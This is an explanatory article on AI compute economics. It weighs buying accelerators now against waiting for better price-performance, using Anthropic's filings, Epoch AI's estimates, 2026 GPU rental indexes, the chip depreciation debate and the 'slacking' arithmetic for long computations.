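# Buying AI compute now or waiting for cheaper hardware, under short and long AGI timelines

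## The choice between buying AI chips now and waiting

The specialised chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) models improve quickly, so a dollar usually buys more computing next year than it does today. This is a reason for AI companies to wait. But some of the people who run these companies believe they have a deadline, which is a reason to buy sooner. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, within a few years. A company that expects AGI in two years seems to need every chip it can get before then, even though next year's chips will do more per dollar.

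Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases in November 2026 as it prepared to go public. Substantially all of that is for computing and infrastructure. Nine months earlier, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why he was not buying more. Patel argued that if Amodei really expected AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners so soon, "you want as big a data center as you can get". It seemed to Patel that Amodei was spending like someone who expected it later. Amodei replied that his spending was consistent with his forecasts because he was less sure when the revenue would come than when the technology would. Ma (2026), in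 *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compared that answer with Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone.

### Compute and its uses

People in the industry call computing capacity "compute". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) defines it to include the specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the power they draw. The chips, called accelerators, do huge numbers of multiplications at the same time, which is most of the computation a neural network needs. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon has Trainium.

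Chipmakers release a new generation of AI chips every year or two. Nvidia followed its 2022 H100 with Blackwell chips in 2024 and Vera Rubin systems in 2026. A new chip normally costs more than the last, but its computing power rises by more than its price, so price-performance, the computing performance per dollar of hardware, improves.

AI companies use accelerators for training, research and serving. Training produces a model by processing huge quantities of text and other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers step by step, often for months. Research means running many smaller experiments to find out what to train next. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer customers, and is the only one of the three that brings in money directly.

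When Amodei explained the economics to Patel, he assumed for simplicity that half of a company's compute goes to training and half to serving customers. But Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that serving took at most 27% of it, while training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude took at least 66%. The split affects when to buy because an accelerator that serves customers earns revenue from its first day, whereas one that runs experiments pays off only if they lead to a better model later. Anthropic treats its machines as one shared pool, so the same accelerator may do both in a week.

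### Owning chips, renting them, securing power

News reports use "buying compute" to mean purchasing chips, signing a multi-year rental contract, or securing sites and electricity. Better chips affect some of these more than others.

An AI chip's market value tends to fall when better chips appear. The old chip still does as many calculations per second as on the day it was delivered, but customers will pay less for them. Suppose a new chip does twice the work of an old one for the same purchase price and the same electricity. A customer who can choose freely between them will pay at most about half as much for an hour on the old chip as for an hour on the new one, so the old chip's resale value falls too. Scarcity can delay this decline, and chip rents did rise in 2026.

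Lenders want protection against this risk. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), summarising reporting in Fortune, describes a $63 billion deal of October 2026 in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company. The company will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom covers the shortfall, which could reach about $43 billion. A representative of the rating agency KBRA said TPUs are riskier to lease to a second customer than Nvidia's GPUs because they suit fewer users.

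Better chips can cost a company money even if it rents its computing, because a multi-year contract fixes the price. If equivalent computing gets cheaper in the second year, the renter keeps paying the old rate until the contract ends. After that, any further loss in the hardware's value falls on its owner. How the two sides share the loss therefore depends on how long the contract lasts and whether the renter can leave early.

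Anthropic's contracts, which Tom's Hardware tabulated, vary widely in how tightly they lock the company in. Its TPU equipment leases through Broadcom are close to ownership, since they run for five years, at about $161.2 billion in rent, and can't be ended except on default. Its agreement with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, is worth up to $120.5 billion and runs into 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Short-term rental avoids the lock-in but costs significantly more than Anthropic's long-term agreements, according to a company statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Anthropic took on $5 billion of short-term capacity in 2026, when customers wanted more than it could supply.

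Securing sites and power means obtaining land, buildings, cooling and either a grid connection or generators. This is why the industry measures its plans in units of electricity. Amodei estimated from mental arithmetic that AI companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026. The commitments can be very long. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter that traces Anthropic's obligations through its suppliers' filings, lists a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus. Observer also mentions a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, which the Financial Times reported and Reuters could not verify.

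Twenty years covers many generations of chips. A site's power supply stays useful when better accelerators arrive, and since new accelerators usually do more calculations per watt, the same site can then hold more computing. Progress in chips is therefore good, on the whole, for whoever controls the power, although a building may need new cooling for denser racks, or the demand may never come.

A buyer can therefore secure power quickly and choose the chips later. A headline total is also a poor guide to how much money depends on today's hardware. Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion total, only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest is spread over the years to 2045.

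None of these options provides computing immediately, though short-term renting is a partial exception. The lead time is the time between ordering capacity and being able to use it. Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, and Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) points out that the company books this capacity before it knows how much its customers will use.

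### How far apart the expected dates lie

Amodei calls the AI he expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that intellectually matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners and can operate any software a person would use for digital work. In February 2026 he estimated about a 50% chance that it arrives within one to three years and a 90% chance that it arrives within ten.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median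 date was 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% of cases in which the panel never agrees this century. If the median answers were one person's beliefs, that person would give AGI only a one in five chance by 2039 and would reach even odds between 2050 and 2065. Amodei put the chance at 90% by early 2036.

Some of this gap comes from differing definitions. The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A laboratory could have Amodei's geniuses running for some time before a product met all these conditions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the forecasting site Metaculus uses a definition that includes robotics, which may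 make it harder to meet than one based on remote office work, but doesn't require carrying out long projects, which makes it easier.

Differences in wording don't explain the whole gap, though. The institute's panel also answers narrower questions, such as whether AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of these forecasts were for far less than the heads of AI laboratories were warning of.

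Predictions of when AGI will arrive also change. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he thought it might be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he said two to three. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) adds that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so it is uncertain exactly how his estimate changed. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, professional forecasters at the AI Futures group, moved their dates later during 2025 and then sooner in 2026.

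### Buyer S and buyer L

Two hypothetical buyers start with the same money, customers, suppliers and prices, and differ only in when they expect AGI. Buyer S has short timelines and expects it in 2 years, while Buyer L has long timelines and expects it in 10.

Counting from November 2026, S expects AGI in late 2028, which falls inside Amodei's range and matches Hassabis's latest estimate. L expects it in late 2036. L's timeline is long by the AI industry's standards, but L still expects AGI more than a decade sooner than the institute's median expert does.

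Suppose next year's chips give 40% more computing per dollar, each buyer has $1 billion to spend, and chips arrive as soon as they are ordered. A buyer who waits a year gets what $1.4 billion would buy today, but goes without the chips in the meantime. That year is half the time left before AGI for a buyer with a two-year timeline, and a tenth for one with a ten-year timeline.

Suppose a chip lasts five years. If S and L both buy chips today, S's will have three years of use left when AGI arrives on S's schedule, while L's will have worn out five years before it arrives on L's. If AGI makes compute far more valuable, S can hope that chips bought today will gain value too. L has to justify the same purchase by what the chips earn from customers or contribute to research before they wear out.

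### What a purchase might give away

If the two buyers would act differently, an outsider might infer their beliefs from their orders. Economists call this revealed preference, which relies on what people give up instead of what they say. Patel used it when he took Anthropic's restraint in buying compute as a sign that Amodei's timelines were longer than the ones Amodei stated.

Statements about AGI are weak evidence of belief because speakers risk little by making them and the statements serve other purposes. A speaker who predicts the wrong date can later give a new one. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Executives also have investors to persuade and researchers to recruit.

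A compute contract is harder to revise than an AGI forecast. Reuters, citing an earlier, confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus, reported that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that about 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) repeats the figure but cautions against comparing it with later totals. An order also has a date, a quantity and a price, and it does not depend on a definition of AGI.

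But the inference depends on what exactly the buyer has put at risk. A contract with a 90-day exit puts much less at risk than its face value, and a site lease is better evidence of expected demand for computing in general than of expectations for the next two years. A buyer may also be front-loading, which means buying or reserving capacity earlier than present needs require, as Meta has said it does. It may do so as insurance against an AGI date it thinks unlikely. Customer demand like Anthropic's would lead L to order chips too. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and the company says that demand has consistently exceeded the compute it had.

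## How fast computing gets cheaper, and why rents rose in 2026

The 40% yearly improvement in the example of buyers S and L is close to what researchers have measured, although real improvement comes in jumps. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval for the yearly growth is 36% to 66%.

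### What a dollar of hardware buys

Epoch looked at what buyers actually bought. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, its researchers took estimated sales of 24 accelerators and calculated:

performance per dollar = sum of (each chip's performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (each chip's price × units sold)

A chip that sells in huge numbers therefore affects the result more than a rare one. Performance means the peak operations per second on the chip's specification sheet, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so without the multiplication a switch to shorter numbers would look like a performance gain. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, the growth rate is 45%.

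The 49% comes from a trend line fitted through all twelve quarters. Using only the endpoints gives about 40% a year, since performance per dollar at the end of 2025 was about 2.5 times its level at the start of 2023.

Performance per dollar grew unevenly, however. From 2023 to mid-2024 it rose by only about 6% a year, because most of the money went to the same chip, Nvidia's H100, whose price fell only slowly. Epoch puts that price at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. After Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived, performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. Chips bought in 2025 gave on average 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

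By Epoch's figures for the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB200 provided 1.76 times as much computing per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. The GB300, a later Blackwell chip, provided 2.33 times as much, and Google's TPU v6e 5.88 times. Buyers switched quickly to newer chips. Spending on H100s and the closely related H200s fell from about $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to about $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, when buyers spent $32 billion on GB300s.

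Buyer S, with two years to go, may see one of these jumps or none, while Buyer L has time for several and can reasonably plan around an average. A buyer who waited from the start of 2023 to mid-2024 got less than 10% more performance per dollar, but one who waited from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 got more than twice as much. Growth of 49% a year, for example, would multiply performance per dollar by 2.2 in two years and by about 54 in ten. However, Epoch's interval gives a ten-year multiple of anywhere from roughly 20 to 160, and three years of sales are weak evidence for a forecast that long.

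Many buyers didn't wait for the better chip even when it was already on sale. In the last quarter of 2024, the GB200 gave about 1.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as the H100, but buyers still spent $19.6 billion on H100s and H200s and $7.7 billion on GB200s. Epoch's data don't show why. Blackwell chips were new and may have been hard to get, and peak performance per dollar doesn't measure how soon a buyer can get a new kind of system working.

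### What the estimate leaves out

Peak performance is the most a chip can deliver, and how much of it a buyer gets depends on the AI model, the software, the memory and the network between chips. Epoch uses one price for each chip except the H100 and H200, so its estimate misses later price changes for the other chips. The prices cover the accelerator but not the rest of the server.

Epoch counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturers, but it counts Nvidia's chips at the price Nvidia charges, which includes a large profit margin. The TPU v6e's figure of 5.88 is therefore close to what Google itself gets per dollar. A customer who rents a TPU from Google also pays Google's margin, which Epoch leaves out.

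An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 found slower progress. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all models, every 2.07 years for those common in machine learning, and every 2.95 years for the best model available each month. Based on that evidence, Epoch AI considered a doubling time below two years implausible. But the older study measured 32-bit arithmetic and weighted every model equally, regardless of sales. The intervals for its machine-learning GPUs (1.54 to 3.13 years) and for the newer estimate (1.4 to 2.3 years) also overlap, so the two studies don't establish that progress has sped up.

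*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only Nvidia's data-centre chips, from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years for 32-bit, while release prices doubled about every 5 years. These rates look faster than Epoch's because they mostly measure performance per chip. If the performance and price trends describe the same chips, they imply that performance per dollar doubles about every 2 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 2.5 years for 32-bit. The 32-bit figure is nearly the same as the one in Epoch's older study.

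Both groups find much slower progress than "Huang's law", Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang's claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such estimates compare old chips' performance on 16-bit numbers with new chips' performance on numbers as short as 4 bits. They think this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and that chipmakers can't keep shortening the numbers.

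Memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. The same paper found that the speed at which Nvidia's chips read and write their memory doubles about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. On the same assumption, memory speed per dollar takes around ten years to double. Much of the work of serving a chatbot depends on memory speed, so an old chip can stay more competitive for that work than its arithmetic speed suggests.

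Epoch's data end in 2025, which is their biggest gap for anyone buying now. Nvidia has since begun shipping Vera Rubin, which probably raises the performance side of the ratio. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). But hardware prices rose too. eRacks (2026), a server maker, published purchasing records showing that the price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 card rose from $8,565 at launch to $16,000 in under 18 months. The card's performance didn't change, so a dollar spent on it bought 46% less. eRacks was arguing that customers should buy servers soon, and this is a workstation card, so the figure is no guide to what Microsoft pays for a rack of Rubin chips.

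Scarce memory is pushing up costs for large buyers as well. The price of DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, rose tenfold in a year, according to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, which the company attributed mainly to multi-year memory agreements. The German market report *Nvidia Aktie* says that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, stated in November 2026 that the company was still filling existing orders on old terms and would apply new pricing from its next fiscal year. Buyers who order later may well pay more per chip, and it is unclear how much of Rubin's advantage the higher price will offset.

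### What an hour on an H100 has cost

Rents followed a different path from hardware. They fell steeply from early 2024 to late 2025, then climbed through most of 2026.

Published rents include several kinds of price that shouldn't be combined into one trend line. A contract price is what a customer agrees to pay for months or years. A spot or on-demand price is for capacity by the hour, with little or no commitment. An advertised price is what a provider posts, whether or not anybody pays it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that most GPUs are rented under privately negotiated contracts of at least six months. Providers rarely change their posted on-demand prices, so in a shortage capacity can sell out before those prices rise.

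Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reports that the H100 began renting at about $4.70 an hour in 2023 and that desperate start-ups soon paid more than $8. Barkr, which tracks second-hand GPU prices, places the peak at about $8 in early 2024. Supply then caught up, and rents fell to about $2 as rental companies competed to rent out their many idle GPUs before newer chips arrived.

By October 2025 the price of a one-year H100 contract had fallen to $1.70 an hour in SemiAnalysis's index, which is based on a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers and checked against actual transactions. That same month, Barkr reports, Microsoft's Azure cloud was advertising a single H100 in its East US region at $6.98 an hour, about four times the contract price. Combining Azure's price with SemiAnalysis's later figures in one series would show rents collapsing in months when contract prices were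 rising.

The one-year contract price passed $2 in late January 2026 and reached $2.35 in March, 38% above its October low. A company that rented one H100 around the clock for a year would have paid about $5,700 more if it had signed in March instead of October. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, so it knows the market firsthand but also has some interest in portraying it as tight.

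Other indexes also show the rental price of an H100 rising in 2026. The data company Silicon Data put it at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 in August, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Ornn, a trading platform for computing capacity, put it at $3.28 on 7 September, up 22% in a month, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). Over those 30 days, the price fluctuated between the mid-$2 range and above $3.

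EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals from specialist GPU providers stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, up 4.6% from 30 days earlier. A separate sample of 36 advertised rates had a median of $3.53.

| Date | H100, per hour | Kind of price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About $8.00 | Market peak | Barkr |
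| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | $6.98 | Advertised by Azure | Barkr |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn's hourly index | 정 |
| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals, specialist providers | EconoTimes |
| 12–18 October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised, median | EconoTimes |

### Newer chips and a muddle of percentages

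Rents for newer chips also rose, though indexes differ on how much. The investor Tunguz reports that Ornn's spot price for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, while its premium over the older H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80. By 7 September, Ornn's price was $6.75 for the B200, nearly triple the early March price, and $4.56 for the H200. Silicon Data's B200 price rose by less than a fifth, from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August.

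Prices also varied widely between individual transactions. SemiAnalysis described customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity on Amazon's cloud. B200s have no single market price because they can differ in location, network connections and how long the customer may keep them. The exchange operators CME and ICE still plan futures on Silicon Data's and Ornn's indexes, but regulators had not yet approved them when Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* appeared.

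Two sets of percentages from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, both based on Ornn's data, have added to the confusion. Asianet Newsable reports that rents have risen since January 2026 by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200, 65% for the RTX PRO 6000 and 35% for the H100. It also reports that rents were 9% to 143% higher than straight-line depreciation would imply, where a GPU loses the same amount of value every year for six years.

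The Russian-language article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives different figures for the rise in rents since 1 January: 143% for the H200, 111% for the B200, 73% for the RTX PRO 6000, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the older A100. Asianet Newsable gives the same range, 9% to 143%, for how far rents stood above the depreciation schedule, so the article most likely reports that gap as the rise. If so, Ornn's H100 rent was up 35% since January, and the 54% is its gap above the schedule.

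The gap is also hard to interpret. If the schedule declined from January's rents, every chip's gap would be larger than its rise, but the gaps for the H200 and the B200 are smaller. The schedule must therefore start from some other price, which neither report gives.

### Why rents rose

SemiAnalysis attributes the increase in rents to a surge in demand while the supply of GPUs grew more slowly than planned. Much of the new demand came from AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and call a model at each one. A chatbot's answer might be a few hundred words long, whereas an agent writing software can run for hours, and a customer can run many agents at once. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion three months later, as use of Claude Code, its programming agent, grew rapidly. Image and video generation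 also added to demand, as did companies running freely downloadable models on rented GPUs.

Higher memory prices limited the supply of GPUs for rent. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading towards four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised the price of AI servers by considerably more than their own costs had risen. Some rental companies calculated that new servers would no longer earn enough, so they delayed or abandoned installations. As a result, GPUs that might have been available to rent in the spring did not reach the market.

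Existing customers also kept their old chips. GPUs normally return to the market when a contract ends, but in early 2026 AI laboratories renewed their H100 and H200 contracts, in some cases until 2028, and customers with on-demand GPUs kept paying for them so as not to lose them. Most providers told SemiAnalysis that they had no H100s or H200s becoming available. New customers had to bid for what was left, and rental companies that saw prices rising hurried to order more hardware, which tightened the supply of servers further.

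It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributed. Tunguz points out that jumps in B200 rents have lined up with releases of major AI models since September 2025. That fits the demand explanation, but big releases are now so frequent that some would coincide with rent increases anyway. Usage statistics are incomplete, and they can't distinguish stronger demand from shortages of chips, buildings and electricity. SemiAnalysis gives the most detailed account of how the shortage developed, but bases it partly on anecdotes from its own deals.

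Nvidia described a similar market on its November 2026 earnings call, where Kress said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100 and H200, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that rents for the B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60% since its introduction. Kress also said that Nvidia computing at both large and specialist cloud companies was running at full capacity, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site.

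"Up to twice" describes the most extreme renewals, and Nvidia benefits when customers believe that old chips hold their value. Still, SemiAnalysis had also found strong renewal prices in the spring, with some H100 contracts renewing at the same rate as two or three years before. Even an unchanged rate was remarkable, because newer chips clearly beat the H100 on price-performance.

Kress also said that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI services meter usage, had fallen by nearly 60% since May. Token prices can fall while rents rise if each GPU produces far more tokens per hour. For example, if a GPU's rent rises by 60% and the price of a token falls by 60%, the operator has to sell four times as many tokens per hour to keep rent at the same share of revenue. Better software, more efficient models and fuller use of the machines can each supply part of that increase.

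Economists call one version of this the Jevons paradox. When each use of a resource becomes cheaper, people may find so many more uses for it that total consumption rises. An office that couldn't justify having an AI agent check every invoice at last year's token price may do so at this year's lower price.

### The dispute over how long chips keep their value

The rise in rents bears on a 2025 argument about whether AI companies were hiding the real cost of their chips. A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, subtracting part from each year's profit. This yearly charge is called depreciation. For example, the charge for a $26,000 chip is $4,333 a year over six years or $8,667 a year over three. The company has already spent the cash either way, but assuming a longer life makes its early profits look better.

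The useful life a company assumes for its hardware can change its reported profit by billions of dollars. In January 2025, Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. This reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to its net income, according to Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026), which cites Meta's annual report. The GPU rental company CoreWeave assumes six years, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*.

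In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor portrayed in *The Big Short*, accused the big cloud companies of fraud, saying they stretched these lifetimes to understate depreciation. DSHR's Blog's *Depreciation* (2025) compared AI chips with bitcoin-mining machines, which miners had depreciated over five years even though better machines made them uneconomic after about 16 months. The newsletter ARPU cited Amazon's price cuts on older GPUs alongside Huang's joke that once Blackwell was shipping, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* argued that new chip designs reduce a GPU's value more than wear does.

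Falling rents supported the sceptics until late 2025. A chip that rented for $8 an hour in early 2024 and $1.70 on contract in late 2025 seems unlikely to have a six-year useful life, even allowing for the different kinds of price. Rents then rose in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that even an H100 was worth more than a year earlier because computing was still scarce. Meta owns many H100s, so he has an interest in saying this, but the rental indexes support his claim.

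The A100 is a more direct test than the H100 of the claim that AI chips are worthless after two or three years, as bitcoin miners' machines were. It was already six years old in 2026, so a six-year depreciation schedule would have written its value down to zero or close to it. But Ornn's data show that it cost more to rent in the autumn than in January. Customers still find it useful, which counts against the claim.

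Burry could still be right about newer purchases. Rental prices in 2026 reflect that year's shortage, but a GB300 bought in 2026 and depreciated over six years has to bring in enough rent until 2032. Whether H100s are holding their value also depends on the starting price. For example, if the hourly price started at $4.70 in March 2023 and fell steadily to zero over six years, it would be about $1.90 by October 2026, well below the $2.74 of completed rentals. Starting from the $8 peak in early 2024, it would be about $4.40, far above $2.74. Someone who bought H100s expecting to rent them out at $8 an hour for years lost badly, even if the market later looked healthy.

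Second-hand GPU prices have been steadier than rents, at least by Barkr's count. Its resale index reached an all-time high in March 2026, when hourly H100 rents were still 60 to 70% below their 2024 peak. This may be because a used GPU's price reflects several years of future use, so a bad quarter in the rental market affects it less than it affects that month's rent.

### Better chips and dearer hours

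Epoch's figure measures how much performance a dollar buys when someone purchases hardware, while a rental index tracks the price of one hour on a particular chip. That rental price depends on demand for computing and how much of it is already installed.

A better chip limits how much an old one can rent for, and that limit rises with the better chip's rent. If the new chip does twice the work and rents for $4 an hour, the old one can rent for at most $2. If a shortage raises the new chip's rent to $6, the old chip's limit rises to $3, a 50% increase, even though the new chip still does only twice the work. Ornn's September prices fit this pattern, with the H100 renting for about half as much as the B200 and both costing more than they had in the spring. When new chips are sold out, old ones can rent for more than this limit.

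Falling hardware costs should eventually pull rents down, because high rents encourage people to buy and install more chips. This happened between early 2024 and late 2025. But adding capacity takes time, and in 2026 demand grew faster than companies could add it. Newcomer reports that two investors turned down deals in businesses that trade computing capacity, partly because they couldn't tell whether the shortage would last.

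Someone who waits a year for better chips may therefore get more performance for the same money and still end up worse off, if an hour of computing was especially valuable that year. Buyers S and L both face this trade-off, and the result for each depends on what they would have used the chips for while waiting.

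## When waiting finishes a large computation sooner

Waiting makes the most sense when the chips will run only one calculation, which takes years and is worth nothing until it finishes. A buyer who waits gives up no income or useful results in the meantime, and faster chips can make up the lost time.

### The arithmetic of slacking

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) shows when waiting to buy a computer finishes a calculation sooner. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics holds. It considers a researcher with a fixed budget who buys one computer and runs one calculation on it to the end. It takes Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months.

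Let N be the number of months the calculation would take on a computer bought today. If the researcher waits s months before buying, the new computer is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so:

finish time = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

If a calculation takes 40 months on today's hardware, a researcher who buys now finishes in month 40. One who waits two years, as in the paper's example, can buy a computer about 2.5 times as fast, run it for 16 months and also finish in month 40. A researcher who waits about 11 months finishes sooner, in month 37.

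Another month of waiting is worthwhile as long as it shortens the run by more than a month. Each month of progress cuts the run by about 3.9%, and 3.9% of a run is more than a month only if the run is longer than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Gottbrath and colleagues call this the critical timescale, t_c. Any calculation shorter than that finishes earliest if it starts immediately. For a longer one:

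best delay = t_c × ln(N / t_c)

The researcher finishes soonest by waiting to buy a new computer until one could do the job in 26 months. For example, if a job would take 41.2 months on current hardware, the best delay is one year, and the job finishes about three months sooner than if it had started immediately.

Some scientists took the advice seriously. *Computational Asteroseismology*, an astronomy project that built its own parallel computer, checked its calculations against the 26-month threshold and reported that they fell below it. Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, recast the argument as a race between a group that starts now and a rival that waits for a faster machine. He concluded that nobody should buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years, but noted that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

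Space travel has the same problem, which Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called the "wait calculation". A crew that sets out for Barnard's Star may arrive to find that people who left later, in a faster ship, got there first. If the speed of travel grows steadily, one departure date gives the earliest arrival. Kennedy also warned against waiting indefinitely for a breakthrough, because leaving earlier may be better if growth changes.

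### Two years of computing or ten

AI chips have improved at nearly the pace that Gottbrath and colleagues assumed. Epoch AI measured 49% yearly growth in performance per dollar, which gives a critical length of 1/ln(1.49), or about 2.5 years.

Suppose AGI needed a fixed, known amount of computing. Buyers S and L have the same sum, which each can spend only once, and they get their chips as soon as they buy them. S thinks today's chips would take two years to do the job, and L thinks they would take ten.

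| Chips bought after | S's job finishes after | L's job finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 1 year | 2.3 years | 7.7 years |
| 2 years | 2.9 years | 6.5 years |
| 3.5 years | 4.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 5 years | 5.3 years | 6.4 years |

S should buy now. L should wait about three and a half years, until the same money buys four times as much computing, and would then finish near year 6.

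L's best delay hardly depends on the exact rate of progress. It is 3.7 years at 36% a year and 3.2 years at 66% a year, the two ends of Epoch's confidence interval. Buying a year or so too early or too late also delays L's completion only slightly, as the table shows.

L's forecast is odd, though, because a buyer who could finish in six years by waiting shouldn't expect AGI in ten. If the ten years already include the best delay, the computation must be much larger, about 50 years of work for today's chips, and L should buy 7.5 years from now. In this simple setting, anyone who expects AGI more than 2.5 years away should buy 2.5 years before they expect it.

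### How long to train a model

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), written for Epoch, applies the same reasoning to AI. It considers a developer who wants to do as much computation as possible on a fixed budget before a model's release deadline. The total computation is the performance of the chips on the day of purchase multiplied by the time left to use them. It is largest when the time left equals one divided by the growth rate of chip performance, which is again the critical length. With Epoch's older, slower estimate of hardware progress, the longest sensible run is 3.6 years.

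Researchers also keep finding algorithms that reach the same result with less computing, and a run that starts later can use them. Sevilla and colleagues used a measured 44-fold gain over seven years, which lowered the limit to 1.2 years. When they added the growth of training budgets, the limit fell to 6.5 months for a developer who can't add chips during a run. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer can add chips, and the limit in that case is 10.2 months.

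Epoch AI later repeated the estimate, assuming that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which is faster than in the earlier estimate, and that hardware improves by 35% a year. This gave a limit of 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Training times for the largest language models had been growing by about 40% a year since 2020, so Epoch expected them to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Replacing the 35% with the newer estimate of 49% only shortens the limit to about 8 months, because most of the benefit of starting later comes from better algorithms.

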